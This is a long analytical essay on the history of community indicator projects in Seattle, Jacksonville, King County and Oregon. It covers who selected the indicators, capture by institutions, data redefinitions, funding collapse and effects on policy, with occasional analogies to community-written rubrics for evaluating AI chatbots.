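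The task team, not the panel, cut the list to 40. Kim says the team considered whether an indicator could be measured, whether data were available and whether professionals would find it credible. These criteria are sensible, but none reflects how much an indicator matters to residents. They also work against the most original suggestions, because there are probably no data on something nobody has thought to measure. Some unusual measures survived. The Context Institute, which published a magazine on sustainability, highlighted gardening, volunteering in schools and public participation in the arts.

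One of the project's four criteria for a good indicator was appeal to the local media. The best-known choice, the number of wild salmon returning to local streams, clearly met it. Alan AtKisson, a co-founder, explained in an article for the Context Institute that salmon runs reflect water quality and river health, but that electricity use and water consumption also affect them. Residents can therefore tell from a falling count that something is wrong, but not what is causing it.

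AtKisson also mentions that most residents would have guessed the city's air was getting dirtier, when air quality had actually improved by 65 percent over the decade. Residents had chosen a measure that could show them to be wrong, which is reassuring about its validity.

Swain raises a different concern about projects like Seattle's. Somebody always picks indicators from a mass of data for a purpose, so he thinks projects should ask "whose subjectivity" they are following. In Jacksonville, the volunteers tried to work out what residents already meant by a good quality of life. In Seattle, the founders began with sustainability, an idea from the environmental movement, and the panel worked out what it meant locally. Swain asks why a community should accept the sponsors' viewpoint over anyone else's. He had helped run the Jacksonville project, but he also recognizes that residents may overlook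 something important, such as pollution that drifts downstream to other people, and that an outside idea can bring it to their attention.

### The technology indicators

Seattle's information technology department wanted to know how computers and the internet were affecting the community, so it hired Sustainable Seattle to help design the process. The process began in February 2000 with a one-day forum for 135 people, including members of neighbourhood groups, social service providers, business people, politicians and activists. The participants agreed on categories of things they valued and suggested some indicators for each.

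A committee of 20 to 25 experts then filled gaps in the forum's suggestions and cut the list to 60 candidate indicators. Staff emailed some of the participants for help narrowing it further, then sent the resulting draft to everyone who had attended the forum. The committee received their comments, and a revised draft went out for another round of comments before the set was final.

Sending the list back gave participants a chance to object if the experts had dropped something or changed its meaning, though the experts could have ignored their comments. Sustainable Seattle's panel had no such chance after the task team's cut. The department also ran telephone surveys to reach people who might not come to a forum, such as new immigrants and small-business owners.

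### Communities Count and the argument over income inequality

Communities Count is a report on health and social conditions in King County, which includes Seattle. County public health staff managed the project, again with Sustainable Seattle as a consultant. Eisinger (2002), who worked in the health department, says that residents and technical experts chose 29 indicators over 18 months. According to Communities Count (2005), more than 1,500 residents took part through a random telephone survey, focus groups and public forums.

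The telephone survey results pointed to income inequality as a major cause of social and health inequalities. Some members of the steering group didn't want it on the list, because it might alienate "people in this community that have money". This was a real concern, since the project depended on outside funding. But they couldn't deny that the measure was important to the people the project was meant to serve. The dispute ended when the members most opposed to letting residents' choices decide the list resigned. The others kept income inequality on the list, and the Communities Count website still included it in 2025.

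This choice is the best evidence in these projects that residents changed what a list contained. It's usually hard to know what organisers would have picked on their own, but here some of them said they would rather leave the measure out. Jacksonville's rule might have excluded it, since a diverse group may not agree on whether a wider income gap makes life worse.

The story comes from a 2002 interview with Lee Hatcher, a former director of Sustainable Seattle who advised the project. The people who resigned might have told it differently, perhaps as a disagreement about what belongs in a health report. Residents' support for the indicator shows that they cared about inequality, but not that inequality makes people ill, which is a question for epidemiologists, or that the county's statistic measures the kind of inequality they had in mind.

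Residents also named things that no agency had data on. Sandra Ciske, who managed the project, said that when government asks people what matters, "they come up with a lot of things that aren't available". Sustainable Seattle's task team had often had to drop such indicators, but the staff on this project collected new data for them. Their telephone survey asked about social support and how closely knit people's neighbourhoods were.

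That kept the list closer to what residents meant, but Eisinger, Ciske and Horsley note that the survey was in English. Newcomers who spoke little English couldn't answer it, though they may have had the least support of anyone on their street. The health department used qualitative methods to hear from groups that the telephone surveys had missed. Those methods help explain the groups' situation but don't correct the survey's percentages.

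### The Cascadia Scorecard

Northwest Environment Watch, a Seattle research group now called the Sightline Institute, decided against a public process for its Cascadia Scorecard, which tracks trends across the Pacific Northwest. Its staff knew Sustainable Seattle's work well and wanted something more like the Doomsday Clock, which symbolizes how close the world is to nuclear war. They collected about 1,000 indicators from published reports and looked for a handful that would reveal as much as possible about the region.

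The group consulted specialists on each topic and asked whether scientists and journalists would find an indicator compelling and easy to understand. It didn't ask the same about the general public or invite non-experts to comment on the selection. It held focus groups with conservative and liberal consumers, but as part of its marketing. It couldn't afford a proper public process across such a large region, and it doubted that one would produce a short list.

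Specialists were probably better than a volunteer panel at spotting a misleading statistic. But the staff decided what counted as progress, and nobody checked whether the region's residents agreed.

### Were the residents' lists too long?

Alan Durning, the group's director, thought projects modelled on Sustainable Seattle ended up with a grab bag of indicators. In his view, the lists lacked a point of view or a story because everyone involved had to agree on them. He compared this to writing a novel by committee. He said forty indicators might be a fantastic data set for professionals, but not for busy editors who wanted to know what was going on.

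Miller (2005), who studies how governments use science, also calls such lists "grab bags" in *New Civic Epistemologies of Quantification* and notes that planners often find them too broad to guide officials. But Miller thinks they are valuable as a first step, because they record what people in a place care about. On this view, the lists are meant to be broad, and a list limited to one clear theme would leave out most of what the panel had said.

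Both views have some merit because the lists served different purposes. A short list is easier to remember and report. A longer list is safer once people start trying to improve the numbers, provided it covers more of what people value.

Durning may also have been wrong to blame public participation for the length. In Oregon, a state board drafted a set of indicators, which the state called benchmarks, and 18 legislative committees reviewed it. The legislature adopted 259 benchmarks in 1991, more than six times the number of indicators Sustainable Seattle published. Lists probably grow long when many people each want something included and few are willing to say no to the others, whether they are legislators or residents.

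### Who had the last word

Drawing up a long list was easy in all of these projects, so a good deal of the power lay with whoever shortened it.

| Project | Who proposed indicators | Who made the final selection | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacksonville | Over 100 volunteers in nine subcommittees | The same subcommittees | 75 |
| Sustainable Seattle | A task team, then a panel of about 150 | The task team | 40 |
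| Technology indicators | A forum of 135, then experts | Experts, after two rounds of comments | Drawn from 60 candidates |
| Communities Count | Residents, through a survey and meetings | Residents and experts, with a steering group | 29 |
| Cascadia Scorecard | Staff, from about 1,000 published indicators | Staff, with advice from experts | A few |

Jacksonville's volunteers had the most direct control, but they were people with free evenings and an interest in civic affairs. Sustainable Seattle's panel members had varied backgrounds. Meadows mentions a Boeing executive, an Episcopal priest, a union representative and campaigners for minority rights. But Sustainable Seattle's *History* (2008) calls the members "civic leaders", and most seem to have already spoken for some organisation. Only Communities Count used a random sample, which reaches people who would never volunteer for a panel.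 But people who answer a telephone survey can't argue with other respondents or see how their answers are used.

Researchers have compared resident and expert selection more generally. Pettibone (2012), in *Sustainability indicators in an evolving sustainability information system*, summarises a distinction that Reed and colleagues drew in 2005 between those who want objective indicators that would work anywhere and those who want indicators that mean something to the people who live with them. The second group often values the process of choosing more than the result. Reed and colleagues argue for combining the two. Work by Fraser and colleagues (2006) supports a similar division of labour, in which residents keep the indicators relevant and government helps make the data reliable.

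The Seattle projects fit that advice fairly well. Miller observes that citizens often care less about accuracy and consistency than about whether a measure reflects something meaningful in local life. Pettibone reports that critics found Sustainable Seattle's indicators lacking in rigour. Residents are therefore well placed to judge whether a definition matches what people mean, but they are a poor substitute for a statistician when checking whether the numbers match it. The danger in combining the two is that the statistician objects last and can get an indicator removed, as happened with the 99.

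Eckerberg and Mineur (2003) compared five indicator projects in two Swedish municipalities, Stockholm and Sundsvall. They classed each project as closer to citizen-led or expert-led, based on who was involved, whom the indicators were for and how the project defined sustainability. They concluded that the approach affected how people used the indicators, and that citizens needed a role beyond the opening stage. Bell and Morse (2001, cited in Pettibone) likewise found that indicators from local people were used more than those from outside experts. Neither finding shows that the indicators were valid, because people can use a bad measure for years.

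It's also unclear how much any of the lists depended on who attended. Miller found that two communities' lists typically shared at most one or two indicators. The lists differ partly because the places do, and Swain points out that a salmon count would mean nothing in Jacksonville. But some of the variation could be chance, and none of these projects seems to have convened a second panel to find out.

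Much of the evidence on the Seattle projects comes from archives and from 71 interviews, mostly from 2002 and 2003. Of the interviewees, 29 worked for the city or county, and only six were politically active citizens not backed by an organisation. Interviewees like these can say why a panel dropped an indicator and whether the final version still meant what they had intended, but they can't tell us if people really help each other in a neighbourhood that scores well on social support. That would need a separate check, such as comparing the scores with residents' answers about who drove them to hospital the last time they needed it.

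## Case histories: how indicator sets changed and who took them over

Sustainable Seattle published its first report in 1993 with 20 indicators and added 20 more for its second in 1995. Pettibone reports that the project influenced at least nine other indicator sets in the region over the next decade. Public bodies managed eight of them. The volunteers kept their list, but governments mostly built their own instead of adopting it, and officials usually had more say in what those lists included.

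Planning agencies built their indicator sets first. A 1990 Washington State law required large and fast-growing counties and cities to plan where new homes and jobs would go, and officials wanted to see whether growth was following the plans. Communities Count and the technology indicators came next and gave residents a bigger role. By the early 2000s, the city's environment office had chosen a much shorter list of indicators.

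| Indicator set | Who ran it | Measures | What the list was built on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable Seattle | Volunteers | 40 | What a civic panel valued |
| King County benchmarks | The county | 45 | Growth policies that the county's cities had agreed on |
| Regional Review | A council of local governments | 31 | A long-term regional growth plan |
| Comprehensive plan indicators | The city | 25 | The goals of the city's plan |
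| Environmental Action Agenda | The city's environment office | 16 | Targets for particular city departments |

### Policy first, indicator second

Sustainable Seattle had started with what residents valued and then looked for a number to measure it, whether or not any government had a policy on the subject. Cynthia Moffitt, who founded King County's programme, said, "We chose the policy first", and explained that all the cities had already agreed on it. Her staff then found an indicator for each policy.

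When an indicator worsens under this method, readers know which promise it concerns and who made it. But the list can only cover subjects on which officials already have a policy, so no indicator will show a decline in something residents care about but their government has ignored. The county's list was broader than its purpose suggests, since it included the high-school graduation rate, and the city's planners drew on values that residents had defined. Still, the county's indicators measured how well its plan was working, which may differ from how well residents thought the county was doing.

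The environment office went further and gave each of its 16 measures a target and a department responsible for reaching it. Its director, Steve Nicholas, had co-founded Sustainable Seattle. He doubted that his list would be as compelling as the volunteers' because it was "mostly internally-generated". The list was also short and came with consequences. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, that combination can lead people to neglect work that isn't measured. The histories of these projects don't establish whether this happened in Seattle's departments.

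### Deliberate revision in Jacksonville

In Jacksonville, the volunteers revised the list themselves. In 1991 a task force set a target for each indicator for 2000. From 1992 a volunteer committee reviewed the figures every year, giving a gold star to indicators that were moving towards their targets and a red flag to those clearly moving away. Many targets proved far from feasible, so the next ones, set in 2001, were for only five years ahead.

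Swain says the targets, stars and flags made the project more visible and useful. They also added a source of inconsistency. The committee used its judgement to decide whether a trend deserved a star, and its members changed, so two committees could have labelled the same trend differently.

The 2000 overhaul took almost 90 meetings over about six months. Nine groups each reviewed the indicators for one area of life. Staff then reshuffled the members so that people who had worked on different areas, such as health and schools, had to work out together how those areas affected each other. The volunteers also decided to report some indicators for the whole region and others for parts of the county, which partly fixed the problem of misleading county averages.

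But the list kept growing and eventually passed 180 indicators. *Community Quality-of-Life Indicators* (Ridzi, Stevens and Davern, 2020) describes how JCCI, the nonprofit that ran the project, cut the published set to 50 after a citywide exercise in which 16,000 people said which issues mattered most to them. The book doesn't identify who chose the 130 or so indicators to drop, a kind of decision that had mattered a great deal in Seattle.

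JCCI had considered combining its indicators into a single yearly index but decided against it, so dropping one indicator didn't change the figures for the rest. Readers like a total, though, and a local newspaper article, Resident News' *JCCI releases annual Quality of Life Progress Report* (2014), led with the news that more than half of 31 indicators had improved or held steady. Suppose a list has 20 indicators that are improving and 20 that are getting worse, and the volunteers drop ten of the worsening ones because few people care about them. The share improving rises from half to two thirds, although nothing in the city has changed. Removing a criterion from a rubric can shift its average score in the same way.

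### Changes in the data

An indicator can also change while its name stays the same. Swain gives several examples from Jacksonville. The state legislature redefined the high-school graduation rate. Reports of child abuse spiked when officials caught up on several years of paperwork. Fire and rescue services switched from manual to computerised records of their response times. In the Seattle area, the number of days with good air rose from 73 in 1980 to 343 in 1998, then fell to 272 in 1999, which reflected a stricter federal standard for particulate pollution.

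An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a school district follows 1,000 pupils a year. In the first year it counts diplomas and equivalency certificates, which people can earn by exam after leaving school. In the second year the state tells it to count only diplomas.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomas | 700 | 720 |
| Equivalency certificates | 60 | 60 |
| Rate under the old definition | 76% | 78% |
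| Rate under the new definition | 70% | 72% |
| Rate the district publishes | 76% | 72% |

The rate rises by two points under either definition, but the published rate falls by four. If the volunteers had set a target of 80%, the shortfall would seem to double from four points to eight, and the schools might get a red flag for a year in which they improved.

JCCI dealt with such changes in three ways. Its staff sometimes left a visible break in the graph and sometimes recalculated the whole trend under the new definition. In a few cases the volunteers dropped the indicator. Recalculating is the best of these, but in the example it only works if the district kept separate counts of diplomas and certificates in the first year. AI evaluations avoid this problem if someone has saved the old answers.

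### How the Seattle and Jacksonville reports ended

Sustainable Seattle published its third citywide report in 1998. Pettibone counts four reports in the 1990s, but the group's own account, Sustainable Seattle's *NABRS Project* (2009), gives the number as three. The group ran a neighbourhood project from 2004 to 2006 with support from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, and announced another in 2009. Pettibone writes that it had "gotten out of the indicator business" by 2012.

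The reason is less clear. Pettibone tentatively suggests that the group had chosen measures for the values they represented and then struggled to find the data. She also mentions that the group had no clear audience. Money had been short from the beginning. When the volunteers weren't sure they could afford to print their first report, the city offered to buy 2,000 copies to hand out at meetings about its own plan.

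In Jacksonville the main cause was a loss of funding. According to Jax Daily Record's *JCCI evolving into Citizen Engagement Pact*, the city and other agencies once provided 70 percent of JCCI's budget, but this support declined around the time of the 2007–09 recession. JCCI tried to replace it with larger local fundraising drives and contract work as far away as New York and Germany. Resident News' *JCCI evolves as leader of new PACT* reports that its chair made an emergency appeal for funds in April 2016, citing a lack of such contracts. The organisation became a looser alliance of local groups in early 2017. It had recently released the 31st edition of its quality-of-life report, which seems to have been the last.

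Some former supporters relaunched JCCI in 2021, but they hadn't solved the funding problem (Boles, 2021, *JCCI Community Research Group Returns After 5-Year Hiatus*). *Catalyst Northeast Florida seeks quality-of-life collaboration* (Marbut, 2024) reported in November 2024 that nobody had made an annual effort to assess local quality of life since JCCI closed.

Jacksonville's volunteers controlled their list of indicators, but the city provided much of the money for staff, so a budget cut could end the project even if no one changed the indicators. There's no sign that the city cut the money because it disliked the results, and a recession is enough to explain the cut. A group that writes criteria for AI systems could be just as vulnerable to a funding cut if one foundation or company pays for its platform.

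### Capture

Capture means that an institution with a stake in the results gains control of what a project measures or how it reports them. Housing developers had a large stake in King County's indicators but didn't control them, so they hadn't captured the project. They were among the main groups that demanded the indicators, because they feared that officials would use the growth law to block building or steer it towards favoured projects.

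Seattle's city departments had a stake in the 16 environmental measures and some control over them. The city had created the list itself, so the problem was that it was assessing its own work, not that it had taken the measures over from residents. Lynn Helbrecht, who helped run a state panel on sustainability, called this "a question of vested interest" even when nobody knowingly distorts the numbers, and she thought an agency needed a nonprofit partner to be credible.

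Jacksonville's city government now has its own indicator website. The city's announcement, *Mayor Deegan Launches “State of Jax” Initiative to Power Data-Driven Decisions* (2025), lists six partners, including two universities and United Way, and promises dozens of local indicators drawn from standardised national datasets. It mentions no process for residents to choose them. Because JCCI's report had stopped years earlier, this isn't capture either, but residents who once decided what to measure now mainly appear as users of the data.

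*Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* (Cobb and Rixford, 1998), drawing on a 1960 history, recounts how Massachusetts replaced the first directors of its Bureau of Statistics of Labor. The state created the bureau in 1869 under Henry Oliver and George McNeill, who sympathised with the labour movement. They set out to show that employers paid workers less than their labour was worth and that entrenched interests kept it that way. Property owners complained that the two men were forcing the facts to fit their theories. After the Labor Reform party collapsed in 1872, the governor replaced them with Carroll Wright, who took over in 1873.

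Wright presented himself as a neutral technician who collected facts and avoided theories. Cobb doubts this neutrality because Wright argued publicly that the facts would prevent labour agitation. Wright later became the first US Commissioner of Labor and held the post for twenty years. Cobb thinks later statisticians learned partly from his example to describe social conditions without asking what caused them.

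The property owners had a stake, and the change of director gave them a bureau that no longer asked the questions they objected to. But the case is an imperfect example of capture. The governor made the appointment, and Cobb doesn't show that the owners told him whom to choose. Oliver and McNeill also weren't a community panel, and they lacked the methods to prove their theory. Wright's figures may well have been more accurate, but the bureau became worse at measuring what workers wanted to know.

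Sometimes capture affects only how indicators are reported. In the 1970s the US government began publishing a series called *Social Indicators*, and some of its supporters hoped it would become a regular assessment of how the country was doing. Cobb reports that political pressure within the Nixon administration turned the volumes into chartbooks full of facts without interpretation. The government ended the series after the third volume, in 1981. Denis Johnston, who oversaw the second and third, partly blamed the fact that descriptive statistics can't explain anything, so politics probably wasn't the only reason the series failed.

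### What official records leave out

An institution can also gain control by deciding which parts of residents' input to record. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, studied how this happened with three government technologies in Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland. They argue that an agency can only account for what it has recorded, and that it usually sets the categories for recording public input before it holds any meetings. The most serious objections, such as that the system shouldn't exist, tend not to fit those categories. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap" and think it can happen even when everyone involved means well.

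Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, uses an algorithm to score families for risk when someone calls its child-abuse hotline. In its published answers to common questions, the county says that community engagement was a priority and counts six meetings about the project. Another official document shows that the outside participants included service providers, advocacy groups, foundation staff and a family court judge. None of the documents lists scored families among the participants. Researchers had found that affected families objected to treating poverty as a sign of risk. The official documents discuss data ownership, accuracy and racial disparities, but they don't mention the county considering this objection.

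In Detroit, the police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or the council's approval. At a hearing in 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. A council member explained his vote by saying that crime victims wanted every available tool. In Pandey and Saxena's reading, his explanation turned an objection to the whole system into one preference to weigh against another. The council extended the contract. The following year it passed an ordinance requiring a hearing and a vote before the police could acquire new surveillance technology. However, the police could bypass the vote in an emergency, and the police decided what counted as an emergency.

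Oakland did better. By law, its council can approve surveillance technology only after it has considered the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and found that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions that helped:

- The law made refusal possible before any particular proposal came up.
- The commission was independent of the police.
- The agency had to make the case for the technology, instead of residents having to make the case against it.
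- The agency had to report every year.

Residents had won these conditions through years of political organising, but the escape was only partial. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to hand over documents the commission had requested. The commission also only advises, so the council makes the final decision.

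Pandey and Saxena offer limited evidence for their theory. They both coded all 22 documents, but they settled disagreements by discussion and did not report how often they had agreed. They picked the three cases to show different versions of the problem. For the Detroit hearing, they relied on a radio station's report, which is weak evidence of what the official record left out. They treat Oakland's successes as an exception that clarifies the theory and its failures as confirmation, so it's hard to see how Oakland could have counted against the theory.

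The basic point still applies to AI evaluations, because a rubric is also a set of categories. Patients can use one to say that a chatbot should be more respectful, but it has no place for the objection that the clinic shouldn't use a chatbot for bad news at all. The clinic could then truthfully publish a high score and report that it had consulted its patients.

### The case for government adoption

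The best argument for letting governments run indicator projects is that theirs have sometimes outlasted independent ones. County staff managed Communities Count, which grew from 29 indicators to the 38 reported in Sustainable Seattle (2008). It still had a website in 2025, long after the reports from Sustainable Seattle and JCCI had ended.

Official support was less generous than this suggests. In 2000 a planning council in King County passed a resolution asking for a new Communities Count report every two years but provided no money for it. The county mostly contributed staff time, and the steering group had to find outside funding. Moffitt had to get a state grant for the county's benchmarks, and her successor spent about a quarter of a full-time job on them. Still, a small amount of staff time every year may help a project more than a large grant that runs out.

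Governments can also attach consequences to indicators. Moffitt wanted every county department to adopt indicators and track its own progress, but many staff resisted because they didn't want to be judged that way. Their resistance suggests they expected the indicators to matter more than a volunteers' report they were free to ignore.

Swain compares Jacksonville with Santa Monica, California, where the city government developed the indicators and the council formally adopted them. Santa Monica's indicators fed directly into the city's decisions, but many residents knew little about them. Some elected officials took this as a lack of political support, which put the project's future in doubt. In Jacksonville, residents felt that the indicators were theirs, but no public body had to respond to them. Swain recommends a partnership between government and citizens, but this doesn't settle who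 decides when the two disagree.

Oakland's law offers one possible model for community-written criteria. A government could pay for the staff and testing, while only an independent residents' body could change the criteria. Any agency that went against that body's findings would have to publicly justify doing so. This would keep some of the benefits of government money without giving officials control of the content, but it would still depend on the government continuing to pay.

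### Projects that disappeared

These histories all cover unusual projects. The Community Indicators Consortium, a membership network for people who run indicator projects, keeps a database of more than 300 and sees dozens start and end each year. Most leave little for researchers to study. Those with archives, founders willing to give interviews and a reputation abroad were probably better run or better funded than the rest, so the histories are likely to make resident-written indicators look more durable than they are. The histories may also miss the crudest cases of capture, because a project that an institution quietly took over may no longer look like a community project.

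Advice on how to keep a project going has the same weakness. The consortium's guidance, which Ridzi and colleagues include in their book, draws on interviews with the managers of ten projects judged successful partly because they had lasted. It recommends broad partnerships and regular revision of the indicators. Both may help, but projects that failed might have done the same things. The book cites Jacksonville's cut from 180 indicators to 50 as an example of good revision, but JCCI had closed by the time the book came out. To learn what makes projects last, researchers would need to follow every project that started in a given year, including those now forgotten.

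## Surveys and case studies: whether indicators affected policy

Sustainable Seattle was famous among people who run indicator projects. In 1998 Redefining Progress, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, surveyed 170 indicator groups, and 54% of them named Sustainable Seattle as a model or a motive for their own work. That figure may be slightly high, because Alan AtKisson, one of Sustainable Seattle's founders, led the survey. Pettibone also reports that Sustainable Seattle's members were invited to at least 22 conferences around the world in the 1990s. Neither figure shows whether the indicators changed anything in Seattle.

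### The argument over Sustainable Seattle

Jeb Brugmann thought the indicators had very little effect. He ran the International Council for Local Environmental Initiatives, which had drafted Local Agenda 21, a programme for sustainable development in cities. In a 1997 article in *Local Environment*, he criticised Sustainable Seattle for failing to change formal city policy and called its effect "catalytic" at best. He blamed its independence, which left it without ties to major institutions or the city's official planning. He may have overstated this separation. According to Kim, the city never formally adopted the indicators, but its planning department used them when it updated its general plan.

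Pinfield replied in the same journal that being a catalyst was the point. He thought the project spread locally relevant ideas and measures, which improved public debate about particular policies and the region's direction. This fits Judith Innes's account of how indicators influence public policy. She argued that an indicator matters most once a community takes it for granted, because shared assumptions determine what counts as a problem and which solutions anyone considers. For example, once everybody sees salmon as a sign of a river's health, a developer who wants to bury a stream will have to answer questions about salmon, even if nobody involved has read the report.

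Cobb doubts that indicators deserve the credit for this. People who work together for months may well come to see a problem the same way, but another joint project might have had the same effect. Pettibone defends Sustainable Seattle by arguing that critics shouldn't judge a project meant to raise public awareness as if its goal were to pass a law. That's fair, but such a project still needs evidence that awareness rose.

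Counting new laws won't settle the argument, because Innes's account could be true even in a city whose laws stay the same. If she is right, people who never attended a workshop should start describing the city's problems differently, and opponents in a dispute should start to share some premises. These changes should also be larger than in similar cities without an indicator project. Nobody seems to have made that comparison for Seattle. Pettibone concedes that the residents' liberal attitudes may have produced the indicators, rather than the indicators making the region more sustainable.

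Most ordinary residents had never heard of the area's indicator projects, according to the little evidence there is. Cynthia Moffitt of King County's benchmark programme said the public didn't even know that the county had a boundary for urban growth. Steve Nicholas, one of Sustainable Seattle's founders, thought the group had succeeded mainly inside local government. So if the indicators created a shared understanding, it was probably among officials.

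### South Lake Union

Seattle's 2003 report on its comprehensive plan included indicators of growth in each area, and both sides of a dispute over the South Lake Union neighbourhood cited them. Council members and citizen groups who opposed more development there used them to argue that the city should spend its money in other neighbourhoods. Developers and other council members used the same numbers to support the mayor's plan to invest more in South Lake Union.

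Fast growth in a neighbourhood can be a reason to stop investing there, because it has had its share, or to continue, because the investment is paying off. Lish Whitson, the planner in charge of the indicators, said that both were "legitimate decisions from the same data". His own department supported the investment, but he explained that this was because it worked for the mayor, who had made the decision, and not because of the data.

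The case doesn't fit either side of the earlier argument well. These indicators had the link to official planning that Brugmann wanted, but they still didn't determine the policy. The shared numbers also didn't bring the two camps closer, which is what Pinfield might have hoped they would do. Moffitt recalled a very conservative Republican and a very liberal Democrat both "jumping up and down" with pleasure when the county's first benchmark report came out. She took this to mean that they could at least start a conversation. But politicians may also find it easy to welcome a report that leaves them free to do what they already wanted.

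A community that scores chatbots could have the same problem. If the clinic's chatbot gets 0.65, managers can call that a decent start or a failure, depending on whether they want to keep it. Patients could prevent some of this by agreeing on a minimum acceptable score before the test.

### Decisions that indicators did influence

Ron Sims, then King County's elected executive, gave an example of an indicator changing his mind. The county used to protect wetlands for the sake of salmon, he said, "because we had a fish measure". It bought land along the shores and thought it was doing a great job. Sims then learned from ecologists that wetlands far from any stream also matter, because they create small habitats for many other species. The county then gave wetlands their own policy, separate from salmon protection.

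This is real influence, and following the salmon decline did lead Sims to a broader view. But his account also suggests that the fish measure had already narrowed the county's policy. Officials protected the wetlands that helped the number they were watching, and ecologists had to point out what it missed. A rubric could narrow a developer's attention in the same way, even if the developer sincerely wants to help.

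The evidence that indicators affected budgets is weaker. As a county council member, Greg Nickels organised public forums on topics from the 2000 Communities Count report. At the launch of the next report in 2002, when he was mayor of Seattle, he said he had used the earlier data in public budget hearings. But politicians tend to praise reports at their launches, and citing data at a hearing doesn't mean that it changed any spending.

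Seattle's technology indicators are a stronger example of indicators affecting policy. A citizens' advisory board used them to set priorities for the city's technology grants according to each neighbourhood's need. The board had money to give out and a rule for dividing it, so a different number could have led to a different decision. Others used the indicators in ways the organisers may not have expected. A cancer research centre used the figures on internet access to plan an online prevention campaign, and a software company and a television station used them for marketing.

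Sims also valued Sustainable Seattle as a credible outside "validator" for the county's plans because, he said, people suspect self-interest when government publishes a report. This role gave the group some influence over what the public would accept, but it also meant that an official could cite the indicators when they suited him and not mention them otherwise.

### What projects know about their own effects

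Seattle might be unusual. In *Do Indicators Help Create Sustainable Communities?*, Gahin, Veleva and Hart (2003) estimate that dozens, if not hundreds, of sustainable-community projects had begun in the United States since 1990. Few such projects seem to have measured their own effects.

Macdonald, Rust and colleagues were helping to build a community indicator project in Winnipeg and wanted to learn how other such projects track their own performance. For *Measuring the Performance and Impact of Community Indicators Systems* (2012), they emailed 25 projects that they considered examples of good practice, most of them in the United States, in December 2010. Thirteen replied, including those in Jacksonville and Seattle.

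| What the project tracked | Projects, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Any measure of its own performance | 9 |
| Visits to its website | 8 |
| How people used the indicators, or what policies or actions followed | 4 |
| Improvements in the indicators that it could credit to its own work | 1 |

The twelve projects that didn't reply may well have tracked even less. Macdonald and colleagues, who were building such a project themselves, conclude that the effect of these projects on their communities is "currently unknown".

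They also suggest that website visits, newsletter subscriptions, public involvement and citations can together strongly indicate impact, even if nobody can trace a change in policy to the project. This is hard to accept after South Lake Union, where both sides cited the city's indicators in a live policy dispute. The report would have scored well on citations, yet the department's position didn't depend on the data at all, so attention can be a poor proxy for influence.

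### Why description seldom led to action

Cobb argues that this disappointment is old. Around 1910 the Russell Sage Foundation, an American philanthropy, paid for a survey of industrial conditions in Pittsburgh. So many other cities then wanted one that the foundation couldn't fund them and offered technical advice instead. More than 2,000 local surveys followed, on subjects such as schools, public health and crime. Citizens' committees, church federations and chambers of commerce ran them, expecting an informed public to press for reform, but the political results seldom lived up to their hopes.

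In Cobb's view, the surveys failed because they recorded symptoms without explaining them. A town that learns its unemployment rate still doesn't know whether to pay for training or try to attract employers. It needs a theory of what causes unemployment and a way to test that theory. Cobb gives Honolulu as a good example. Residents there wondered whether more tourism would bring more jobs, so they compared the size of the industry with the number of jobs in the region. They found that growth in tourism didn't necessarily bring growth in jobs, which led them to favour a more diverse economy.

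The Honolulu group at least asked a question it could answer with the data, but comparing two trends in one place is weak evidence about causes. Cobb makes the same point about California, where crime fell after the state passed a harsh sentencing law. But the economy was recovering at the same time, and crime also fell in cities such as New York that had no such law.

People also act without good measurements. Cobb notes that photographs of dead fish did more to bring about the American water pollution laws of the 1960s and 1970s than any careful monitoring. By contrast, researchers in the 1970s developed scientific measures of noise and linked it to stress, but governments did little about noise.

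Cobb's other main lesson is that indicators work better when the people reading them control the resources needed to respond. Santa Monica found that only 15 percent of its municipal vehicles ran on reduced-emission fuels and made a plan to reach 75 percent by 2000. The city owned the vehicles, so it didn't have to persuade anyone else. A volunteer group that publishes the local unemployment rate has no such power, but it can look for someone who has. A regional development agency adopted an indicator of wages by industry from a project around Reno, Nevada, and used it to decide which employers to attract.

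While working as a consultant and researcher on an indicator project in Fife, Scotland, Rowan (2002, *Sustainable Development Indicators and Local Government*) similarly found the indicators valuable for managing performance, but thought effective action would depend largely on the quality of local government.

Cobb also warns that if every group involved has to agree, the list will probably contain little that challenges how things are done. Cobb cites reports on working conditions in Silicon Valley and on racial inequality in Pittsburgh, whose organisers could be blunt because they hadn't insisted on consensus. Communities Count fits this pattern, since income inequality stayed on its list only after the strongest opponents had resigned.

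These lessons are plausible, but Cobb supports them with selected examples and doesn't count how often each lesson holds. The Santa Monica example is also only a plan, which could still fail. A fairer test would be a government that had adopted indicators and linked them to a large budget it controlled.

### Oregon's benchmarks and the state budget

Oregon tried this with the benchmarks its legislature had adopted in 1991. The Oregon Progress Board, a state body of citizen leaders chaired by the governor, consulted the public, but the board and the legislature decided what to include, so the benchmarks weren't strictly community-written.

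In 1992 Governor Barbara Roberts expected a large budget shortfall. She required each state agency to start from 80 percent of the expected cost of its current services and then argue for the rest, according to a history of the board appended to *Oregon State Legislators' Use of Oregon Benchmark Data in Legislative Decision-Making* (Misaras, 2007).

| Part of the budget | What the agency had to show |
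|---|---|
| Up to 80% of the cost of current services | Nothing about benchmarks |
| From 80% to 90% | A link between the programme and a benchmark |
| Above 90% | A link to one of 17 urgent benchmarks |

An agency whose services would cost $100 million therefore had up to $20 million that depended on the benchmarks. The board estimated that the rule shifted about $130 million, some of it to watershed health, the prevention of teenage pregnancy and preparation for work. No other civic project described here shifted nearly as much. In 1994 the governor asked agencies to reorganise their programmes around the benchmarks within their existing budgets, and the effect was smaller. This suggests that much of the effect in 1992 was due to the money.

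But the rule rewarded agencies for linking their programmes to a benchmark, whether or not the benchmark improved. An agency had to show only that its programme was related to teenage pregnancy, for example, not that fewer teenagers were getting pregnant. The $130 million is evidence that indicators can redirect spending, but it doesn't show whether life in Oregon improved as a result.

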